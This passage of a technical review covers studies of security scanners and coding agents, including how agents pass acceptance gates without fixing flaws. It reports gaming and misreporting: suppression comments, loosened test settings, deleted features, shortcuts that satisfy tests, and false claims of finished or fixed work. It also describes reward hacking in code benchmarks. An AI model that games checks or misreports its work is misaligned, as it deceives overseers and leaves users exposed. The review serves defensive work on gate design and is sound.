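| Path traversal | Missed, because most programs join paths and open files | Reported if the rules cover file names inside archives |
| Unlimited decompression | Missed | Missed by most rule sets |
| Missing authorisation | Missed | Missed, because the policy isn't in the code |

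A developer who ran both kinds of scanner would therefore learn of two or three of the five weaknesses.

This uneven coverage is typical. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 scanners from the research literature. Together they can detect 161 types of weakness, but most concentrate on a few well-known types, such as injection and memory errors. Attackers can rarely exploit the weaknesses the scanners find.

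### Scanners that contradict each other

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked the same code with three scanners. They applied four methods for making generated code more secure, including SVEN and SafeCoder, mostly to small open models. They then ran the models on more than 2,300 Python tasks that came with functional tests.

CodeQL rated nearly all the code secure, with or without the methods. The other two scanners, Bearer and Bandit, gave much lower figures. For one Qwen model trained with SafeCoder, the share of secure programs was 99% according to CodeQL, 75% according to Bandit and 65% according to Bearer. The scanners' results also conflicted on whether a method helped. PromSec, which keeps rewriting the prompt until a scanner such as Bandit finds no security issues, made Mistral's code more secure according to Bandit but less secure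 according to Bearer.

Dai and colleagues then checked a small sample by hand and compared it with the verdicts of the scanners and of two language models. Their published results cover 42 programs, half of them vulnerable:

| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
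| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama classified every program as vulnerable, so its verdicts were useless for telling secure programs from vulnerable ones. Qwen was little better, and in one case it flagged a program for leaking secrets to its log when the program had no log.

A larger check by hand shows that a scanner can get the total right and still be wrong about many individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers examined 1,080 programs from Bruni's experiment, all of which GPT-4o had criticised and revised. The reviewers found 61% free of the expected weakness and Semgrep found 60%, but the two agreed on only 65% of the programs. The totals were close because Semgrep missed about 200 vulnerable programs and raised about 200 false alarms.

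Bruni and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable when both Semgrep and CodeQL flagged it. When Firouzi and Ghafari checked this test, it identified only 30% of the vulnerable programs, although 76% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Bruni's ranking of prompts could still be correct if the scanners missed about the same share of vulnerable programs under every prompt, but nobody has checked this.

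Rahman and colleagues ran four scanners on code written by newer models and got even weaker results. Security tests had already shown which programs were vulnerable. The scanners reported the relevant weakness in 15% of the working but insecure programs and in 12% of the secure ones.

### Code that looks secure because it does less

The four methods in Dai's study scored worse when the code also had to work. With GPT-3.5, PromSec raised the share of programs that Bandit classified as secure from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed all the tests with no warning from any of the three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

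With another model, DeepSeek-Coder, PromSec cleared the warnings from 43% of the working but insecure programs but also broke them. In 92% of these cases, it had simply removed the risky code. Another method, CodeGuard+, reduced one function to its first line and a few imports.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tried to measure how much this inflates published results. CodeQL rated 54.6% of the code from SafeCoder secure, but only 10.2% worked and passed every scanner. For SVEN, the figures were 66.3% and 7.0%. The lower figures reflect both a stricter security check and a functional test, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flaws that CodeQL missed.

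### Returning warnings to the model

A scanner with many false alarms might still be useful as feedback if the model could tell which warnings to act on. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that runs Semgrep every time the model finishes a line. When Semgrep reports a weakness, the program deletes the flagged code, shows the model the warning and lets it continue from there. One version inserts the warning as a comment in the code. The other, called Steering, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the user's request, and tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

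The researchers compared these versions with older loops that rewrite the whole program after each scan, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without a scanner. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models on three sets of Python tasks:

- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, chosen because scanners flag typical solutions to them.
- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks whose weaknesses seldom match a scanner's rules.
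- **BaxBench** contributed 84 web backends, on which Semgrep's most common warning contradicts the task.

Code in the last two sets was judged using attacks and security tests. A language model labelled the RiskyPy code, and its labels are rough. Two experts who labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs agreed on only 66% of them, and the model agreed with each expert slightly more often.

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so the agent received almost no feedback about them. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged most of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. Depending on the model, between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure.

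### Overcompliance with warnings

BaxBench shows that models can break a working program by acting on a scanner's false alarm. Each backend runs in a container, an isolated environment, and has to listen on the address `0.0.0.0` so that other programs can reach it. Semgrep flags this address because it can expose a program to the whole network. In 79 of 83 cases in which the original program had worked, the models removed the address, despite a prompt to put the task first.

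With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's backends that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that the attacks broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, mainly because the attacks could no longer reach the server. The share that was both secure and working fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. One of the older loops, which used Bandit's reports, left only 2.4% of DeepSeek's backends working, and no attack succeeded against any of them.

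Human developers who see too many false alarms tend to ignore the scanner, which leaves working code alone. A model that acts on every warning does more damage because it changes working code, and a user may not notice the damage until the program is deployed.

Models do sometimes keep required behaviour despite a warning. Another Semgrep rule flags code that fetches an address received at runtime, as the importer's link feature does. In 53% of the RiskyPy cases with this warning, DeepSeek kept the behaviour that the task required.

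Warnings helped most when the fix was a simple substitution, such as replacing Python's XML parser with a safer one. Following the rule against pickle usually requires more restructuring. DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 7 of 12 such cases and broke the program in 2, while the larger Qwen model did so in 3 of 14 and broke the program in 6. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that contradict the task before the model sees them, and letting the model contest a warning by explaining why the task needs the flagged behaviour.

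### Why the guiding scanner makes a poor judge

Four of the methods used scanner warnings to guide three models on RiskyPy, which gives twelve comparisons with unguided code. In all twelve, the guidance significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no scanner warnings. An independent assessment found that in only two comparisons the guidance significantly increased the share of programs that worked and were secure.

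One of the two was Steering with DeepSeek. The published percentages for its 219 programs (73 tasks, three runs) correspond to these numbers:

| Programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working, with a warning | 189 | 55 |
| True findings: the program was insecure | 90 | At most 39 |
| False findings: the program was secure | 99 | At least 16 |
| Working, without a warning | 22 | 125 |
| Working and secure | 115 | 141 |
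| Not working | 8 | 39 |

The scanners' count improved by 103 programs, but only 26 more programs were both secure and working. More than half of the original warnings were on programs that were already secure, so when the loop removes those warnings, the count improves but security doesn't. The count also leaves out any flaws the scanners miss, including flaws that the model rewrites in a form no rule matches.

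Testing an agent's code with a different scanner from the one that gave it feedback is only a partly independent check. Semgrep and Bandit have similar rules for pickle, `eval` and several other common patterns, so a model that learns to avoid warnings from one will often avoid them from the other. Cisco's test of CodeGuard had less of this problem, because the agent hadn't received feedback from the scanners used to count warnings.

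Even the genuine gain may have little to do with the scanner. Self-Refine, which uses no scanner, raised the secure-and-working rate by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for Steering. But Steering generated only 1.7 times the output of an unguided answer, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine.

Kadam reviewed studies of such loops and found that they mostly use the scanner's own results to measure security. In one study, the models "fixed" findings that the researchers already knew were false positives.

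### Four kinds of feedback compared

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* gave GPT-5.4-mini four kinds of feedback on the same short tasks, with five rounds for each. Hidden tests measured how much the share of solutions that were both secure and working had improved.

| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Improvement in hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
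| A model that reads the code | 16.0 points | None |
| A model that writes attack tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| FALCON, which runs attacks and judges what happens | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

The improvement here was small, but CodeQL did not overstate it, so the gap in Lunghi's study is not inevitable. CodeQL traces data through the code, which may have made its warnings more accurate than those of simple pattern rules, and GPT-5.4-mini may be better at acting on warnings.

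FALCON, the paper's system, splits the work between two models. The first writes a short program that attacks the code, without specifying the correct result. FALCON runs the attack in isolation and records what happens, such as which files the code opened and which commands it ran. Automatic rules check for crashes and known signs of a successful attack, and the second model judges the unclear cases. Judging a record of what happened is easier than reading source code and imagining everything that could happen. GPT-5.2 judged 88% of such records correctly, but only 61% of programs from their source code.

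The attacking model can also produce false evidence, for example by opening a forbidden file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON rejects such attacks, which made up 11% of those written for the SusVibes projects.

The improvement in those larger projects was modest. With FALCON, GPT-5.4 passed the security tests on 25.3% of tasks, up from 20.3%. FALCON's developers ran the comparison, so the result needs independent replication.

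### What a second model misses and invents

Review by a second model is easy to set up because the reviewer needs only the code. Rahman and colleagues paid $7.30 per thousand programs to have GPT-5.6 Sol review them. At the scanners' false alarm rate of 12%, the model caught 21% of the working but insecure programs, compared with the scanners' 18%. That 21% is far below the 70% in Sun's experiment, where false alarms didn't count.

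A model's false alarm can be more persuasive than a scanner's because the model can give a plausible explanation. *Through a Scanner Falsely* (Werrett, 2025) describes a case at Semgrep in which an AI reviewer reported a "critical" flaw that would let attackers take over accounts, and included a command to demonstrate the attack. The code did have the weakness, but the company's servers rejected the requests needed to exploit it before they reached the code.

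Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, some told to look for errors, unanimously agreed on a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that a single test showed did not exist. False reports also waste open-source maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, closed their reward programme for reported flaws after AI-written submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5%.

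A model may be more useful for sorting a scanner's warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, the best method separated real findings from false alarms with 93% to 94% accuracy. It couldn't recover bugs that the scanner had missed, and its answers varied from run to run, so the study used the majority answer from three runs.

### The cost of attack tests

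Attack tests take a lot of work to write, and some attempts fail. Wu and colleagues had five experienced specialists and help from an AI agent, but for 11 of their 326 candidate cases they never produced a set of tests that passed their checks.

A test can also check the wrong evidence. *DualGauge* (2025) describes a vulnerable program and a secure one that return the same empty result when an attacker asks for a forbidden file. The vulnerable program opens the file and then fails, while the secure one rejects the path before opening the file. Comparing only the results doesn't distinguish the two programs, so the test has to record which files each program opens.

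Another option is penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the whole system. Hermann and colleagues describe it as slow, costly and dependent on the testers' skill. It can reveal complex attacks but can also miss simple flaws that a scanner would report every time.

For the importer, the sensible combination that takes the least work is a pattern rule for pickle and a few attack tests for the other four weaknesses. The tests take some effort to write, but they can run again after every change.

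### What checks missed in agents' pull requests

Most of these studies use artificial tasks. In real projects, agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that people and automatic tools can review before it is merged into the main code. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala examined 4,022 pull requests by agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Devin, concentrating on settings, scripts and other risky files. Two language models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests for at least one possible security problem. Most were minor, such as installing a tool without specifying an exact version.

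Almost all the serious findings were passwords and keys written into the code. Of 272 apparent secrets, 74 were genuine, and people had introduced about two thirds of those. Sakib and colleagues report that security tools and human reviewers warned about only 14 of the genuine secrets before the code was merged and missed the other 60 (81.1%). However, they label those 60 "silently removed" in their chart, so somebody may have noticed some of them without leaving a comment.

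Overall, agents don't seem to commit credentials more often than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found apparent credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, although Claude Code's rate was 3.3%. Agents can write insecure code even when the task is related to security. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found that the agents repeatedly introduced injection and path traversal flaws.

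Secrets should be among the easier problems to catch because they appear in full in the changed lines. But nearly three quarters of the apparent secrets in Sakib's sample were harmless, as placeholders would be, and reviewers learn to ignore a tool that warns about all of them. Trying each credential on the service that issued it would show which ones still work.

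## Passing the scanner without making the code secure

Because reviewers can ignore a scanner's warnings, many teams turn the scanner into an acceptance gate, an automatic check that a change must pass before anyone can merge it. An agent can still pass the gate by removing the warning without fixing the flaw.

Suppose Semgrep's rule against pickle blocks the importer, and the agent responds with two comments:

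```python
# Settings use our own export format.
project.settings = pickle.load(f)  # nosemgrep: avoid-pickle
```

The second comment is a suppression, a comment or setting that stops a scanner from reporting a finding, so the importer now passes the gate. The first comment is true, since the application does export settings in this format, but a stranger can upload a malicious file in the same format. If the agent knows this and still reports that it fixed the security problem, it has gamed the gate.

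### What counts as gaming

An agent games an acceptance gate when all of these conditions hold:

- The change passes the gate.
- The weakness remains, or it has gone only because the agent dropped something the user wanted.
- The agent aimed for the gate's approval and not for a repair, and did not tell the user.

An agent that writes "I couldn't replace pickle without breaking old archives, so I suppressed the warning" is asking for an exception, which the user can refuse.

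An agent can also leave code insecure by mistake and still pass the scanner. It might switch the importer to JSON but overlook a backup function that unpickles uploaded files. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of agents' security repairs, describes agents that protected one operation but left another route to the same flaw open. Some fixed how the program handled input but not the permission check behind it.

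A suppression is justified when the warning is a false alarm. The comment above would be correct in the nightly job that loads its own pickle file. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first checks whether each warning is real, then fixes the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't. In one of its examples, following the scanner's advice to delete an apparently unused field would have broken the program.

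Training can produce a similar result without any attempt to deceive. If the reward counts scanner findings, as in *SecureCodeRL*, a model might learn to write insecure code that the scanner's rules miss, even where no scanner runs. The user is just as exposed, but the fix is to change the training reward, not the gate.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | The change | The agent's report | If the team removes the gate |
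|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Targets the warning and leaves the flaw, or drops the feature | Calls the flaw fixed, or omits the suppression | The agent no longer makes such changes |
| Honest miss | A real but incomplete repair | Describes the repair and overrates it | The same incomplete repair |
| Justified suppression | A comment on code that is safe in its setting | Names the suppression and the reason | The same code without the comment |
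| Effect of training | Insecure code that no rule matches | Doesn't mention the scanner | The same code |

The change alone seldom shows whether a suppression is justified, because the same suppression can be right in one file and wrong in another. The agent's report helps most when it is frank. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add type information to old JavaScript projects so that a type checker can find code that uses the wrong kind of value. The agents may suppress an error that they cannot resolve without changing what the program does, but they must flag actual bugs for human review.

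A false report is weaker evidence of gaming, because agents also make careless claims when they have nothing to hide. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated claims about checks in 13 of 32 reviews of agents' sessions. Some agents reported clean checks after explicit failures, and others said the code compiled when they had not compiled it.

Experiments that vary the agent's access to the tests give better evidence. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior in a small demonstration application. In six runs, the agents had no access to the suite and wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, they could run the suite and see which tests failed, but not the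 tests' code. Eleven of those runs passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of them the agent had put some of the table's main functions directly into the demonstration, and the library's version was unused or missing.

To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled library functions and reran the tests. In one run, disabling the library's column-resizing code left all 29 resizing tests passing. In another, where the demonstration used the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. One agent reported that it had finished the library when it had written only a single 1,758-line file that contained no library.

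Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were accurate and the agents did produce the behaviour the tests measured. Their experiment used functional tests, not scanners, but a team can test a security gate the same way by deliberately removing a protection. If the importer still passes the gate without its path check, passing is not evidence that the check exists.

### What a gate that counts findings rewards

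Suppose the gate runs one rule for pickle and another that traces links, and rejects any change with a finding. It would treat four versions of the importer like this:

| Importer | Findings | Weaknesses left, of five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
| Both findings suppressed | 0 | 5 | Accepted |
| Links and saved settings removed | 0 | 3 | Accepted |
| All five weaknesses repaired | 1 | 0 | Rejected |

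The last version fails because the scanner probably wouldn't recognise `refuse_internal` as a protection. The gate therefore accepts both insecure versions and rejects the only secure one. To get the secure version merged, its author would have to suppress a false alarm, so a team can't solve the problem by banning suppressions.

An agent can also pass the gate more easily by suppressing a finding than by fixing it. Replacing pickle takes far more work than adding a one-line suppression, and the agent gains nothing from that extra work if only the scanner checks the result.

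### Measured cases

An agent has at least four ways to clear a scanner finding without fixing the flaw: suppress the finding, loosen the gate's settings, rewrite the code so that the rule no longer matches, or remove the feature that triggered it. Researchers have studied some of these much more than others.

**Silencing findings.** The best data on this concerns type checking. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving types in TypeScript. It counted uses of `any`, a keyword that makes the type checker accept every kind of value. Agents added `any` nine times as often as people, averaging 2.16 per pull request against 0.24. GitHub Copilot was an exception and removed more than it added.

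Lee and colleagues had expected agents to exploit the type system to get past checks, but they only counted keywords and did not determine why the agents used them. The agents also used about twice as many kinds of advanced type features as people did, including harmless ones, so part of the difference may come from agents writing more code that involves types.

Direct counts of suppressions are less reliable. *code quality signals analysis*, an unsigned web page, examines 4,656 conversations with a coding agent and reports 2,283 suppressions. Of the 1,304 conversations with errors, it classifies 71.6% as ending in a workaround and 18.2% in a proper fix. It doesn't explain how workarounds were identified or whether the suppressions were already in the code. *codified guidance is insufficient*, a set of unsigned audit notes, describes an AI-assisted project with 1,066 suppressions of a single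 error-handling rule. The notes don't specify whether a person or an agent added them. They also mention a project with suppressions for the security scanner Bandit, but don't give the number.

A team can loosen a scanner's settings by excluding a folder or raising the severity at which a finding blocks a change, and so can an agent with access to those settings. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a case where a type error stopped a project's tests from running. The agent was not allowed to edit the test files, so it changed the test runner's settings to ignore the error. A second model chose this attempt over another because the other used a setting that didn't exist. Ignoring the error may have been reasonable, since it came from how the compiler read a file path, but the second model compared the attempts only on whether the tests would run.

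*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined agents' changes to the files that control automatic builds and checks. For four of five agents, builds succeeded 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points more often when the pull request included such a change. The paper suggests that agents take more care with these files or make simpler changes to them. Loosening the checks would also raise the success rate, so these figures don't show whether agents gamed them.

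Lunghi and colleagues recorded what happened after each Semgrep rule interrupted a model's work. In 57 of 780 cases (7%), the rewritten code worked and no longer triggered the warning but was still insecure. With DeepSeek, this happened in three of the 12 cases that involved the pickle rule.

The paper labels these cases "silenced" but cautions that the model did not necessarily hide the flaw. The security verdict covers the whole program, so a case also counts if the model fixed the flagged line but a different weakness remained. The models were trying to follow a security recommendation, so most cases are more likely to be honest mistakes than attempts to hide a flaw.

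**Removing the feature.** Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in 25 pull requests to well-known open-source projects. The defects broke project rules, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code, and were not security flaws. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times with each of three models. In one set of runs it worked alone. In the others it received findings from a commercial checker, with or without a warning when it deleted a file that the pull request had added. The table shows how many of the 125 runs in each setting cleared the defects by removing part of the new feature:

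| Model | No checker | Findings only | Findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

If success means only that the defects are gone, Fable, working alone, succeeded in 80% of runs. It cleared the defects and also kept the new files in 45% of runs.

Wynter compares the deletions to other cases of agents meeting an objective literally and missing its purpose. But two of the three models deleted features more often without a checker than with its findings, so trying to satisfy the checker can't be the whole cause. Agents without the checker may have treated the offending file as not belonging in the project. The warning clearly helped. Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents also could not compile code or run tests, which might have made them more careful.

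None of these studies measures how often agents deliberately game a security scanner. A study that did would give agents real and false warnings on the same kind of code and let them edit the scanner's suppressions and settings. It would then compare the changes they made with the changes they reported, and with what they do when their code doesn't have to pass the scanner.

### How often people suppress warnings

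Developers often suppress warnings. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, a tool that checks style and looks for likely mistakes. That is about one for every six files, or 1.1 per thousand lines. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 46% of developers said they suppress warnings.

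The usual reasons for suppressing warnings were false alarms, misunderstood messages and project-specific conventions. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) also attributes suppressions of security warnings to frequent false alarms. A large number of suppressions is therefore not in itself a sign that people or agents are gaming the scanner.

Even a well-meant suppression comment can cause harm if it stays after the code is fixed, because it can hide a new problem on the same line. In ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning, often because somebody had fixed the code. Of 1,537 suppressions that they followed over time, 59 may have accidentally hidden at least 184 later warnings in total.

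These figures exclude settings that disable a rule for the whole project, and they cover Pylint, not a security scanner. Nobody seems to have compared how often people and agents suppress warnings in the same projects, so the claim that agents do it more remains untested.

### Reward hacking in coding benchmarks

Gaming a scanner is a form of reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how success is measured. Research on reward hacking in code mostly concerns tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 forms, such as editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. A few are closer to scanner gaming, such as rearranging code to get under a complexity limit.

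One benchmark tests whether models can spot reward hacking in records of 517 coding sessions, 249 of them harmless. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Claude Code generated the sessions and engineers checked them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents hack rewards in real work.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) distinguishes whether tests can be exploited from whether agents exploit them. A model tried to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of existing benchmarks. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, two collections of software engineering tasks. But when a model reviewed 1,344 passing solutions on DeepSWE's public leaderboard, it found only 12 that were wrong. Exploitable tests therefore seem much more common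 than wrong solutions that passed on the leaderboard, and some of those 12 were probably honest mistakes.

Agents sometimes take shortcuts to a passing result. During training and evaluation for *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from the project's history and copied finished code from other folders, much as agents did on SusVibes. This doesn't show how often agents would silence a security warning.

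### Gates that are harder to game

| Defence | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Settings the agent cannot edit | Disabled rules and excluded folders | Comments in the code, rewrites and removed features |
| A recorded reason and human approval for each suppression | Suppressions that nobody has examined | Rewrites, removed features and plausible but wrong reasons |
| Hidden attack tests | Any change that leaves a tested attack working | Removed features, and attacks that nobody thought of |
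| A different scanner for acceptance | Suppressions and rewrites that work on only one scanner | Flaws that neither scanner detects, and removed features |
| Functional tests together with security tests | Removed features that a test uses | Behaviour and attacks that no test covers |

Locking the settings takes the least effort. The gate should load its rules from a place the agent can't write to, and run outside the agent's environment. *Maco-RL* restores protected test files before scoring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes moving only the agent's patch into a separate environment for testing.

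Many open-source projects seem to lack this protection. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that changed both an application and the files that build and deploy it. Projects merged between 43.1% and 56.2% of these pull requests without human inspection. If a change alters the checks that verify it, passing those checks provides no independent assurance.

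Rules about suppressions ultimately depend on code review. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* rejects any suppression without a matching reason at the top of the file, with an error message stating that a human must approve the entry. But the tool checks only that the entry exists, so an agent could write both the suppression and the reason. Abramov recalls a rule at Facebook that forbade suppressing certain other rules, and points out that a determined programmer could suppress that rule as well. A team can make review harder to bypass by keeping approved suppressions in a list that only reviewers can edit. For the importer, the reviewer would need to see the claim "only our own server writes this file", not just "our own export format".

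Hidden attack tests are the strongest defence against silencing and rewriting, because a malicious pickle file works regardless of the comments around the code that loads it. *P2Patch* (2026), a system that repairs vulnerabilities, keeps some attacks out of the repair process and uses them only to judge the final patch. It records a timeout or a program that won't start as inconclusive rather than as a failed attack, because otherwise a broken importer would look secure. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, also bases the attacker's reward on running the code and uses a scanner only for reporting.

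Adding Semgrep to Bandit as a second scanner helps less, because the two have similar rules and miss many of the same flaws. It would still expose a simple suppression, because a comment that suppresses a Bandit warning has no effect on Semgrep.

Attack tests need to be paired with functional tests to catch removed features. Wynter's deletion warning covers only whole files, so it wouldn't appear if an agent cut the link option out of the importer's function, but a test that imports a project from a link would fail.

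A stricter gate can also reject legitimate solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method in which one model looks for ways past a gate and another repairs it. A repair is accepted only if a review finds that no check has become weaker, known good solutions still pass, and a new attempt at the task can still succeed. With the same precaution, a team would discover that its gate rejects the fully repaired importer.

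Agents may look for shortcuts even when the gate is well built. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that closing known loopholes reduced the advantage of using them, but agents kept trying. The paper's training system therefore also monitors agents' steps and penalises suspicious ones. Outside training, an agent's logged attempt to edit the gate's settings would give reviewers a reason to read the rest of the change closely.

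Asking the choir director to approve a suppression would only shift the blame to the director. The platform should leave suppressions to its own staff, or accept one only after the relevant attack has failed against a running copy of the site.
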